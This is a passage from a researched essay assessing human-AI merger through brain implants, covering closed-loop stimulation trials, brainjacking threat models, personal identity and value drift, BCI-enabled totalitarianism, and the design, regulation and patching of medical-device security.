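Krystal and colleagues suspect that the failed trials went wrong by stimulating one site continuously in people whose depression differed. In their own trial at the University of California, San Francisco, patients first spend ten days in hospital with ten temporary electrodes while the team looks for a site where stimulation immediately lifts the patient's mood and a pattern of brain activity that tracks the depression. A permanent implant then provides closed-loop stimulation, switching on only when that pattern indicates worse symptoms. According to *Adaptive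 neuromodulation dialogues*, patients later receive several kinds of stimulation in random order without knowing which they are getting. These include closed-loop stimulation and intermittent stimulation on a fixed pattern, to test whether responding to the patient's brain activity adds any benefit. Krystal and colleagues report immediate improvements in mood, but not how the conditions compared.

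The most persuasive detail from the Zhejiang trial is the response of a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. She improved within a week and stayed fairly stable for more than 40 weeks. Her symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation stopped and eased when it resumed. No blinding was reported, so her expectations may have contributed, but the man in the 2004 case showed a similar pattern.

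If these systems work, they will be the closest thing yet to a machine that monitors how people feel and changes it without needing their approval each time. The patients want this, and it could be a great relief for someone with severe depression. The machine only raises or lowers the stimulation according to an estimate of symptoms, and cannot control what the patient feels cheerful about.

### What a hijacked stimulator could do

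Pycroft and colleagues base their warnings about brainjacking mainly on side effects. If stimulation that a doctor chose in good faith has caused panic in some patients, someone who took over a stimulator might cause panic deliberately.

| Possible harm | What Pycroft and colleagues based it on |
|---|---|
| Return of symptoms, sometimes worse than before | Patients whose stimulation stopped suddenly |
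| Worse movement or tremor | Studies of patients under unsuitable stimulation |
| Increased pain | Reports from patients treated for chronic pain |
| Mania, gambling or hypersexuality | Case reports after DBS |
| Fear, panic, crying or inappropriate laughter | Side effects of DBS |
| Damage to brain tissue | Experiments on animals |
| Behaviour shaped through the brain's reward system | Research on reward in people and animals |

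None of these harms had come from an attack, and Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had attempted one. The only implants researchers had publicly hacked by then were insulin pumps and heart defibrillators. Marin and colleagues later showed in laboratory attacks that an outsider could gain access to a neurostimulator, but they did not test what would happen to a patient.

The inference is reasonable for simpler harms, such as the return of symptoms when an attacker switches off a working treatment. It is weaker for changes in mood or impulse, because a side effect seen in a few patients may not appear in the one an attacker targets. Pycroft and colleagues call several of their scenarios highly speculative and stress that any individual patient is extremely unlikely to be a target.

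They worried most that someone might use stimulation as a reward to reinforce harmful behaviour. Few patients then had electrodes in a suitable place, and they thought the attack would be very difficult because the attacker would need to control the implant for a long time and watch what the victim did. But a merger with write access could allow both long-term control and observation, because the AI would be permanently connected and would observe the person all day.

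They also saw that closed loops could strengthen or weaken security. A stimulator that adjusts itself needs less attention from clinicians, so its manufacturer could make the controls harder to reach. But a closed loop acts on what it measures, so false measurements could lead it to give the wrong treatment even if nobody sent it a false command.

### Attacks on simulated neurons

In *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity*, López Bernal and colleagues used computer simulations to study what attacks might do to neurons. They modelled eight kinds of attack that force neurons to fire, stop them from firing or do both, and named them after familiar attacks on computer networks, such as flooding and jamming.

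López Bernal and colleagues' model had 276 neurons and represented a small part of a mouse's visual cortex. Its wiring came from an artificial neural network they had trained to find the way out of a maze, not from a mouse. Over 27 simulated seconds, the attack with the largest early effect reduced the number of spikes by almost 12%, and the one with the largest late effect by about 9%. They acknowledge that the network was simplistic and that the results need testing in realistic ones.

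*Neural cyberattacks applied to the vision under realistic visual stimuli* (López Madejska, López Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much more realistic simulation, which used a detailed reconstruction of a mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. The model received a flash of light, a film clip and moving stripes as input, and the attacks targeted a quarter or half of its neurons. Blocking activity generally did more damage than forcing it. Blocking affected up to 99% of the spikes, and the disturbance lasted 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for forced activity.

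The larger model also contradicted earlier work on a network of 450 neurons, which had suggested that an attacker would need to block many neurons to have much effect. In the larger model, blocking a smaller share was enough. This disagreement is a good reason not to apply either simulation's percentages to a living brain.

Both studies assume that the attacker already controls an implant able to stimulate or silence individual neurons. A quarter of the 230,000 neurons is 57,500, which is 56 times the number of electrodes on Neuralink's N1, a device that doesn't stimulate at all. The simulations are useful for thinking about implants that don't exist yet, but they didn't involve an animal, so they can't show what a mouse would see during such an attack, let alone what a person would think.

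### Particular beliefs and goals

In these studies, stimulation changed how people moved, how they felt, how quickly they chose and how strongly some urges affected them. In other patients it produced sensations of touch. None of the studies gave anyone a belief or goal that the researchers had chosen in advance.

To show that stimulation alone can give someone a specific belief, researchers would have to pick the belief in advance, such as "my sister has moved to Lisbon", stimulate the person without telling them anything, and find that they now believed it. They would also need to produce a different belief in someone else by changing only the stimulation. Making a person more trusting and then telling them that their sister has moved would not count, because the belief would have come from what they were told.

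Current electrodes are poorly suited to this. A pulse from a DBS contact affects all the surrounding tissue in much the same way, while a belief about a sister and a city presumably depends on a particular pattern among a great many neurons. The usual target also carries little detail. Herz and colleagues estimate that the basal ganglia have roughly a thousand times fewer neurons at their output than at their input. A signal through such a bottleneck can make the rest of the brain wait but probably can't specify a thought.

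Recent work on devices that both record and stimulate has aimed to do the same things more precisely. The 2026 review recommends choosing the target for each patient and stimulating only when the patient's condition requires it. DeepAxtiv and the San Francisco trial both follow this approach. They change where, when and how strongly the device stimulates, which may make it far better at treating depression but does not write a thought.

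Stimulation can affect people's beliefs. The man in the 2004 case had delusions of grandeur, which went away when his doctors adjusted the device. Nobody had chosen these beliefs. They came with the mania, and their details presumably came from his own history and circumstances.

Someone who wanted to influence a merged person might therefore need only to shift that person's mood and then use ordinary persuasion. Suppose stimulation made a person slightly more optimistic and raised their chance of approving a borderline request from 50% to 60%. Out of 100 such requests, they would approve about ten more. They could probably give a sincere reason for each approval, and nobody could tell from a single decision whether stimulation had changed it.

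## Ask whose values would survive a merger

Even if the implant works, nobody can hack it, and no stimulation makes its users more agreeable, advocates of merging still have to show that human values would survive in the merged system and say whose values they mean.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that someone who replaced or extended enough of their mind with AI would still exist. She makes the case in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from one of her books, and again with Cody Turner in *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020). It runs roughly as follows:

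1. A person has essential properties, which they must keep for as long as they exist.
2. Philosophers disagree about what these are. Candidates include the matter of the brain, a soul, and a pattern of memories, beliefs and personality.
3. Swapping brain tissue for AI would destroy a person who is essentially a brain. Drastic changes to memory or character could destroy a person who is essentially a pattern.
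4. The theory friendliest to merging holds that anything with a person's pattern is that person, and this can't be right as it stands.
5. Therefore, someone who merges may cease to exist, even if whoever is left feels sure of having survived.

Schneider supports the fourth step with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan finishes, he is still lying in the machine, still ill. The android has his pattern and believes it is Jake, so on the pattern theory there are now two Jakes, who will lead different lives. One repair is to require that a person also follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner meets this requirement, so on the revised theory copying a mind to a computer doesn't save the person.

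This argument is persuasive about copying, and it raises a worry about products like the one Turner and Schneider imagine, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. It is weaker against the extra layer that Musk described, which would leave the brain in place. Even if a person is essentially a brain, they can survive having electrodes put into it, as thousands of patients have. Schneider replies that additions accumulate. In *The Future of the Mind* she pictures a person who gets a chip for working memory, then another for the internet, then more, and asks when they would stop being the same person.

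Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an external aid can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers such facts. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. By the same reasoning, an AI that someone consulted constantly and trusted could extend that person without replacing them. Turner and Schneider accept part of this. They suggest that if memories make someone the same person over time, a device that recovers lost ones may strengthen that person's identity.

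In the tradition of the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman of 70 is the same person she was at seven because each stage of her life is strongly connected to the next, although little links the two ends. A person might also survive a slow enough merger in this way. Turner and Schneider don't claim to have settled the matter. They recommend "metaphysical humility". They also want regulators to make sellers disclose the controversy, much as clinics offer counselling before a genetic test, and that seems a sensible warning for customers.

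### Surviving with different values

Neither answer helps the safety argument much, because a person can survive without keeping their values. Suppose the five-year product works in 60 monthly steps, and each step changes a random 5% of the customer's commitments. After the last step, only about 5% of the original commitments remain (0.95⁶⁰). On the gradual view, the customer has still survived, because they changed only slightly each month.

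Jake's android, by contrast, may not be Jake, but it cares about everything he cared about and would presumably treat other people about as well as he did. Schneider's argument is therefore mainly a reason for Jake not to pay for the android. Someone worried about dangerous AI should care more about whether the person's values last.

Extending a person's mind with an AI doesn't guarantee that the person's values will survive. If a nephew changes an address in Otto's notebook, Otto will believe the new address as sincerely as Inga believes the one she remembers. By Clark and Chalmers' reasoning, the false belief is Otto's own. An AI could become part of a person's mind in the same sense and still fill it with things the person would have rejected.

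Values might also outlast consciousness. Turner and Schneider describe a "chip test", in which surgeons replace tissue involved in conscious experience with a chip and doctors watch for signs that some of the experience has gone, including the patient's own reports. A reported loss would be strong evidence that it had, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that the experience remained, since a chip that copied the tissue's function perfectly might produce the same reports whether or not the patient felt anything.

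### "It became me"

Musk's prediction that people would experience an AI as themselves has some support from an Australian trial of an implant made by the company NeuroVista. The implant recorded activity on the brain's surface, learned each patient's patterns and warned of epileptic seizures through a hand-held unit. The implant had no write access. Fifteen people received it, and *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of them.

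Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One of them, Patient 6, said the device was "like an alien at first" and later "it was me, it became me". With it she could bathe and bake safely, and she felt nothing could stop her. Patient 4 mostly ignored the device's warnings. Patient 3 had coped by pretending her epilepsy didn't exist, but the device was "always beeping and always red", which made that impossible. She felt she had no control and became depressed.

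Patient 6's account resembles that of Rita Leggett, a participant who has spoken publicly. Before the trial, Leggett barely left the house, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. "We were calibrated together," she said of the device in an interview reproduced in downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. "We became one." ACES (2021), the Australian research centre where Frederic Gilbert worked on the study, reports that she had the implant removed after three years because NeuroVista ran out of funding. A later case report, *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, draws on six years of interviews with one participant and describes lasting trauma after the removal. It suggests that removing the device may have infringed her rights because she lost abilities she had gained.

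So a person can come to feel that a machine is part of her, and can grieve for it. The device in this case only gave warnings, which suggests that the feeling doesn't require a high bit rate or a connection that writes to the brain. The feeling isn't inevitable, though. A two-year study followed 12 people with a different epilepsy implant, which stimulates the brain in a closed loop, and their families. It found that the implant did not transform the patients' personality or sense of self, according to Neuroscience News' *Epilepsy Brain Implant Does Not Transform Patients’ Sense of Self or Personality*.

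The NeuroVista device also had no goals of its own, so the feeling of being one with it can't have been a sign of shared goals.

The feeling also doesn't show where a decision came from, just as it didn't show what caused a result in the experiments with sham feedback. If an insurer persuaded the manufacturer to make the device more cautious, a woman who relied on it would go home more often, see less of her friends, and feel just as strongly that each choice was her own. Gilbert and colleagues similarly note that their interviews record how patients experience an implant but can't establish whether those accounts are accurate, and that someone may become estranged from their former self without noticing.

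### Telling growth from corruption

An AI could change what a person values without malfunctioning, for instance if the person comes to rely on it. Turner and Schneider discuss the narrative theory of identity, on which a person is partly the story they tell about their own life. They consider lifelogs, wearable cameras whose pictures can be edited into such a story, and suggest that people who depend on them may end up with a biography instead of an autobiography. A merged AI would have far more influence over the story. A woman deciding whether to leave her job to look after her father might ask herself what she really cares about, and the AI would supply memories. Because it has learned that she usually wants material about work, she remembers her promotion and not the summer she and her father built a boat. Every memory it supplies is true, but the selection leads her to stay in the job.

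New abilities can change values too. Someone who remembers every insult word for word may find it harder to forgive, or may realize that they provoked many of the insults. Turner and Schneider mention the worry that human limitations protect traits worth keeping, such as humility. But literacy also changed what people valued, and few would give it up for that reason.

The worst changes are probably the profitable ones. Suppose a company sends an update to 10,000 of its users and not to another 10,000. If 52% of the first group then prefer a sponsor's products, compared with 50% of the second, no user could detect the shift by introspection. The difference between the groups is nearly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but only someone with the company's data could make the comparison.

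To judge whether a changed person has grown or been corrupted, it helps more to look at how the change happened than to ask the earlier or later self. A slaveholder who later came to oppose slavery would have rejected that change in advance, and a thoroughly indoctrinated person approves of the indoctrination. If the woman would still stay in the job after learning why the AI had chosen those memories, her preference probably came from her reasons, but if she would no longer want to stay, it came from something else.

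This test is imperfect, because a person can defend almost any preference after the fact, and an AI that shapes preferences could supply the defence. Two outside checks would strengthen it. One is to ask the person again after a long period disconnected, as Meier and D'Sa proposed for patients with stimulators. The other is to see whether the preferences of users with very different lives are all shifting in the direction that suits the company. Anyone who proposes a merger and promises to preserve values ought to specify who will make these comparisons and whether those people can stop an update.

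### One person's aims

If everything in the last few pages went well, the AI would faithfully serve the person connected to it, and so would act on that one person's values. A fraudster who merged with an AI would keep their values and gain a very capable means of committing fraud.

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post in favor of merging, argues that people have no good future unless they become superintelligent themselves. It also warns that even an AI under human control would let awful people do awful things "with way more leverage", so the upgrade must make people wiser as well as more intelligent. No interface described so far makes people both wiser and more intelligent.

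Merging would redistribute influence even among decent people. If ten of a town's 1,000 adults merged with AI systems and could each do the work of 1,000 people, those ten would do 91% of the town's work (10,000 of 10,990 units, counting each unmerged adult's work as one unit). What gets built, argued and sold would mostly reflect what they want, even though nobody else's values had changed. Musk proposes giving everyone an AI, but whether that would prevent the imbalance depends on the price and on who gets one first. Turner and Schneider raise the possibility that only the wealthiest could afford enhancement.

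Refusing may also be harder than it sounds. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, have always said that enhancement should be optional, as Turner and Schneider acknowledge. But if a translator is paid by the page and her merged colleagues each produce 20 times as many pages, the price per page will fall until she can no longer pay her rent, even though she is free to decline the implant. Stephan Adelson, a digital health consultant quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, expects people who embrace AI to have better chances of material success than those who resist it, which could deepen economic, religious and cultural divisions.

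Buterin applies similar reasoning to whole societies. In an essay reposted by MEXC, he says digital technology will inevitably spread, eventually "even reaching the level of our own minds" through brain-computer interfaces, because the benefits are too great and global competition is too strong. He may be right, but people who can't realistically refuse an implant can't bargain over its terms either, including whether it has write access and who controls the updates. Their values would have little influence on the merger that was supposed to preserve them. Schneider objects to this in *The Future of the Mind*, writing that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to decide the shape of the mind.

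### Dictators who can't be overthrown

The most serious version of the worry is that governments could use BCIs to make totalitarian rule permanent, as Rafferty (2020) argues in *A new x-risk factor*. Dictatorships fall partly because people conceal their opposition until they can act on it. A BCI that reads the brain could expose that opposition, and one that writes to the brain could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them from forming. Nuclear weapons, meanwhile, deter foreign armies from intervening. Free countries would still occasionally become dictatorships, as they do today, but they would never become free again.

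Suppose that each century a free country has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 20% chance of becoming free. In the long run, about two-thirds of countries will be free (0.2/0.3). If BCIs cut the 20% chance to zero, eventually no countries will be free. The decline would be slow. Of 100 free countries, 90 would still be free after one century and about 35 after ten.

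Rafferty estimated the chance of permanent global totalitarianism with BCIs within 100 years by multiplying five guesses:

| Step | Cautious guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable BCIs exist and are widely used | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarian rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
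| All five | 0.9% | 5.4% |

The product of these probabilities can't be higher than the lowest one. Commenters on the post thought the first probability was too high, because reading and controlling complex thoughts may be harder than building AI that matches people at most tasks. AI has advanced much faster than implants since then, which supports their view. If the first probability is about 7% rather than 70%, the cautious total falls below 0.1%. The commenters also pointed out that each brain represents complex thoughts in its own way, so a decoder trained on some citizens might not work on others.

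Accuracy would be a problem even for a good decoder. In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 plotters, a decoder that was right 99% of the time would catch 990 plotters and accuse about 100,000 innocent people. No fair court could use it, but a dictator willing to punish a hundred people for every plotter could, so the errors would limit the damage less than one would hope.

The most interesting reply is that free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. Generals might swear to uphold the constitution while an openly inspected device checked that they meant it, which would also lower the 10%. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, suggests that American and Chinese leaders might use such a device to verify that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. This would be valuable if it worked, but it requires only a trustworthy lie detector for a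 few consenting officials and gives no reason to connect everyone else.

A government that wanted to monitor its population would normally have to force implants on people, but after a successful merger the population would already have them. In a journal version of the argument, Rafferty (2021) notes that companies have strong financial reasons to record their users' neural states, and that even democratic governments often requisition data from technology companies. The 0.9% is little more than a guess, but giving whole populations permanent read and write access would make the first step in the table much more likely. Advocates of merger should have to show that it would reduce the danger from AI by more than it increases this risk.

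Buterin strongly favours BCIs but fears that a proprietary one with a hidden backdoor could end mental privacy, so he wants them to be open source, according to Cryptonewz. With many makers and published designs, no single company or state would control every brain. Openness works well against a secret backdoor in ordinary code, but less well against one hidden in a trained decoder. Dictators could also copy the design, add whatever access they like and ban the alternatives, so decentralisation protects people only where someone can enforce their right to choose a different device.

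### Competition from AI with no human part

A merger that kept good values in many hands would still have to compete with AI that has no human part, which niplav expects to win. In niplav's account, the AI holds the pair back while it is less capable than its user. Once the AI is better at most of the work, the human holds the pair back, both by being slower and because someone has to translate the AI's increasingly alien concepts into human ones.

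Suppose a project takes 100 hours, five of which need a person's judgement, and an AI does the other 95 a thousand times faster. The merged pair finishes in about 5.1 hours. An interface that doubled the person's speed would cut this to 2.6 hours. A rival AI that did the whole project at the same speed as the first would need six minutes.

The pair might still win if those hours of judgement made the result much better. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* cites the idea that each field passes through a period when a human and an AI together outperform either alone, before AI alone does better. The argument depends on how long this period lasts. Shulman says available enhancements would let people keep up with human-level AI for no more than "a few weeks or months", because AI research would keep improving the AI while brains stayed much the same. He adds that the combined systems would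 by then effectively be AI. He thinks enhancement could be useful mainly before human-level AI arrives, by helping people make better decisions about the first such systems.

The timing is also a problem. *We have to Upgrade* guessed in 2023 that people were about 15 years from upgrading themselves and about six from losing control of AI. These estimates have wide margins, but they put the loss of control about nine years before the upgrade. Another commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero.

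Governments could protect merged systems by banning AI that acts without a human component. If they enforced the ban, the law rather than the merger would keep people in control, and it would work just as well for people who use AI through a keyboard.

Without such a law, competition would also reduce the human share of decisions within merged systems. The owner of the pair that takes 5.1 hours can halve the time by giving up half of the decisions, and get close to the rival's six minutes by giving up all of them. Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over so many of their skills to non-conscious modules that they no longer experienced anything, and that they could outcompete those who refused. Long before that point, people who kept more decisions for themselves would be losing business to competitors who kept fewer.

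## Judge the safeguards over an implant's lifetime

Competition could gradually reduce a person's share of the decisions over the many years they have the implant. A merger proposal therefore needs safeguards that still work long after the operation, when the AI has changed several times and the company that sold the implant may no longer exist. The initial design matters most because an update can repair software but can't add a missing part to an implanted chip.

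### Design

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) set out a threat model in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. The typical patient in their model has a modern wireless implant, and the typical attacker is an opportunist with little skill. They worry more about attackers who can reach the device through a phone, a local network or the internet than about those who need to touch it.

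They recommend that manufacturers deliver updates without surgery and check at every stage that nobody has altered them. The implant should encrypt everything it sends. Reading data and changing settings should require separate logins, so that someone who steals a read-only login can't alter the treatment. Patients should be able to cancel a login, remove a device they no longer trust and turn the wireless connection off.

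Manufacturers have not always taken these ordinary precautions. Schroder and colleagues reproduce a 2020 survey of seven earlier BCI designs, including one from Neuralink, none of which encrypted its data. The survey is too old to show whether the N1 encrypts data today. It also presented an experimental processor that encrypted data while using less than 15 milliwatts, so limited power is a weak excuse for leaving encryption out.

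Schroder and colleagues recommend that implants be able to return to an earlier version of their software if an update goes wrong, which could rescue a patient whose device would otherwise stop working. But an attacker who can trigger that return could exploit flaws that the newer version had fixed. The FDA advises against such downgrades unless safety requires them, and suggests that the manufacturer cryptographically sign each one as an exception. That seems a fair compromise as long as the manufacturer is still in business to sign them.

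The threat model fits a patient better than a person merged with an AI. Schroder and colleagues assume that a BCI needs to connect only at regular intervals, in a controlled setting, and that people use the login for changing settings only when necessary. An AI that thinks alongside someone would stay connected all day, and if it adjusted stimulation, it would keep that login open all day too. Planning for an opportunistic attacker would also be a mistake. Schroder and colleagues expect high-profile people to face more targeted attacks, and a skilled attacker would have good reason to target anyone whose AI can move money or run a company on their behalf.

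### The off switch

Schroder and colleagues suggest that patients could turn off the implant's internet connection from a phone paired with it by Bluetooth. This works for someone who can use a phone by hand. But if a paralysed woman operates her phone through the implant, and the wireless link is her only way to control the phone, she can't switch the link back on once she has switched it off. If the decoder malfunctions, she may not be able to do either. She needs a control that bypasses the implant, such as an eye tracker or a button a carer can press.

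An abusive carer could misuse a button placed within carers' reach. Paramedics and the manufacturer may need access too, which again creates a conflict between emergency access and security. A proposal should therefore name who can switch the system off and which of them can prevent the user from switching it on again.

It should also specify what stops. Cutting the wireless link doesn't necessarily stop stimulation, since an implant can carry on with its last settings. Stopping stimulation may bring back the symptoms it was treating. Neither would stop an AI agent in a data centre that is halfway through selling the user's shares, so the user also has to withdraw the agent's access to their accounts. The safest arrangement has separate controls for the link, the stimulation and the AI, so that a user who distrusts the AI can disconnect it and still use the cursor to call for help.

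Physical controls can also protect against unwanted commands. The FDA's current guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends that a device require a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before it accepts a command that could cause harm if it came from the wrong person. A clinician who changes a stimulator's settings twice a year would hardly notice the extra step. But someone merged with an AI that adjusted the stimulation every few seconds could not confirm each change, so the company would have to drop the safeguard or limit what the AI may change without confirmation.

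### Approval for sale and approval for a trial

American law has required security information from manufacturers of connected medical devices since 2023. The requirement is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. A company that applies to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale, including how it will disclose them
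- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- provide patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks
- list the software components, including any from other suppliers

The law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly to include Bluetooth and even a USB port that a technician uses briefly, because someone could connect the device even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that a wireless BCI falls outside the definition.

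But section 524B applies only to five kinds of application, all for permission to market a device. Permission to test an implant in people goes through a different process, the investigational device exemption, which isn't among the five. Nearly all BCIs are still in trials, so section 524B doesn't yet cover them. The more than 30 people who have taken part in Neuralink's work received their implants before any duty under the section applied to the company.

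For trials, the FDA recommends a shorter set of documents. The consent form should cover cybersecurity risks. The company should list the software components and explain how it can update the implant, how one attack could affect many patients, and how it protects functions such as programming. The FDA does not include a plan for handling flaws discovered later or the results of security tests, though both would help participants. It reasons that designs change during trials and that too many demands could slow innovation. This is reasonable for a short study, but a participant may keep the implant for years, and a flaw would be as dangerous to them as to a customer.

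Even for products on sale, most of the detail is advice in nonbinding FDA guidance. The guidance also leaves the privacy of patients' data mostly to other laws, because the FDA generally doesn't treat a leak of health information as a direct threat to a device's safety or effectiveness. That position makes sense for a pacemaker's battery readings, but it leaves out much of what a user would want protected in recordings that may contain their inner speech.

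It is less clear how the rules treat an AI in a data centre. The FDA counts update servers and some other software under the manufacturer's control as "related systems", so it might well ask whether an intruder could break into the AI. But the cybersecurity rules don't address whether the AI itself cheats or steers its user. The FDA also expects less security paperwork for device changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. A company might argue that replacing one AI model with another is such a change, even though it could be the biggest change for the user since the operation. Other FDA rules on software changes would still apply.

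According to Schroder and colleagues, the European Union regulates BCIs with a medical purpose as medical devices and others under general product safety law. Those that can stimulate the brain are in the highest-risk class, with safety requirements before sale similar to the American ones, while those that only monitor are in a lower class. The lower class mainly applies to headsets, because the EU regulation puts powered implants in the highest class whether or not they stimulate. The division by purpose is a bigger concern for a merger, because a company that sold implants to healthy people who wanted to keep up with AI could argue that it was selling a consumer product.

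### The 2017 pacemaker update

Approval covers the device as it was when the regulator reviewed it, and most flaws appear later. The best-documented example of fixing a flaw in devices already inside people's bodies is the repair of pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. The Register's *Pacemaker patch passes probe by Food and Drug Administration* (2017) reports that the firm MedSec found flaws in St. Jude's products, bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and then disclosed the flaws publicly.

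The FDA confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could change a pacemaker's commands, drain its battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. According to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), the attacker would need to be highly skilled and close to the patient. Abbott wrote an update that required authorisation from any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker, and an outside security firm verified that the update addressed the flaws.

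Installing it took about three minutes in a clinic, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. The FDA's notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces, put the number of affected devices in the United States at 465,000 and listed how often the company's earlier updates had gone wrong. Multiplying those rates by the number of devices gives a forecast for updating everyone:

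| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old software reloads after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

The update was meant to prevent an attack that nobody had ever seen in a patient. If attacks were random events, like lightning strikes, the fact that none had occurred would put a limit on the risk. When something has happened to none of *n* people, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Here that is 3/465,000, or about 0.0006%, a fifth of the risk that the update would make a pacemaker fail completely. On this assumption, the update might have prevented up to three attacks while causing 14 pacemakers to fail, and leaving the devices alone would have been better.

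Some doctors reached that conclusion. A cardiologist at The University of Kansas Health System advised patients against the patch, judging it far more likely to cause a pacing problem than to prevent a security breach.

However, the risk of attack can rise after a flaw is published, because publication can attract people who had never thought of exploiting it, and a working method can be reused on other patients. Some attacks would also go undetected. An attack could do more harm than a failed update, because a pacemaker that fails during an update does so in front of a clinician, while an attacker could choose a moment when the patient is alone. The FDA recommended that patients who depend on their pacemakers consider having the update where staff could provide temporary pacing, which reduces the harm from a failure without changing its probability. It advised against surgery to replace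 the devices as a precaution.

The updates caused fewer problems than sceptics had feared. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports about 406,000 updates worldwide over two years, in defibrillators as well as pacemakers. Complications of any kind followed 0.032% of them, or about 130, and most were discomfort from the backup mode. About 16 patients needed more surgery. Abbott's rate for major harms such as fainting works out to one person. Abbott attributed the extra operations on defibrillators to an existing hardware fault, and expected new software in the programmer to halve the overall rate of surgery. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but they are close to the forecast rate of 0.003%, or about 12 in 406,000 updates.

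So the update was probably right for most patients, although no one can count the attacks it prevented. More worryingly, only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received it after two years. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* presents a similar figure as a success. It cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next visit, with no pacing failures, and compares this with the surgery they would otherwise have needed. Both views are fair, since patching is far better than operating, but a patch that needs a clinic visit can leave most people exposed for years.

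Some defibrillators could not take a later update. Abbott offered to disable radio communication on these, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. A defibrillator can still protect its owner after that change, but the same change would make a wireless BCI useless.

### Frequent updates to a brain implant

Schroder and colleagues want wireless updates partly because they expect more patients to install them. Speed would matter even more for a merger, since software that connects to a fast-changing AI would itself change often. But small risks add up. Suppose a company updates its implants every month for 12 years, and each update has the 0.003% risk of complete failure reported for the pacemakers. Over 144 updates, the risk to one person is

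1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.43%,

or about one in 230. Among a million users, about 4,300 implants would fail completely, and many of those people might need another operation. Real BCI updates could be safer or more dangerous than this. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the software inside the implant simple, and making most changes on the phone or computer that it talks to.

Wireless delivery also makes it possible to harm everyone at once. If a faulty update disabled one implant in a thousand and went to a million people overnight, a thousand implants would fail. If the company first sent it to 10,000 volunteers and waited, about ten would fail and the company could stop there. Waiting leaves other users exposed when the update closes a hole that attackers are already using, so the company should decide in advance how long it will wait and who can shorten the delay. A staged release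 would not catch an update that causes no malfunctions but makes users slightly more agreeable. Detecting that requires the comparisons of preferences between groups.

### Replaceable cryptography

An implant uses a digital signature to check whether an update came from the manufacturer, and it may use related cryptographic methods to recognise a programmer and encrypt recordings. Anyone who broke the signature scheme could forge an update that the implant would accept.

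Schroder and colleagues put the design life of BCIs at 12 to 15 years, so one implanted today should work until about 2038 to 2041. The FDA recommends cryptography that experts expect to remain strong for a device's whole service life, but nobody can promise that it will. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that someone finds a serious weakness in a particular method. The chance would be about 9% over the three years that a person might keep a phone, and about 37% over 15 years.

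This became much less hypothetical in December 2026. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Even so, they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

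The companies did not name the weakened methods, and their statement does not mention medical devices. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. These are the two most common families of public-key cryptography. Bluetooth's secure pairing uses elliptic curves, so an implant that relies on this pairing alone would need attention, though a manufacturer can add its own protection.

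The US National Security Agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The warning was about government systems, but it applies even more strongly to implants that only a surgeon can remove.

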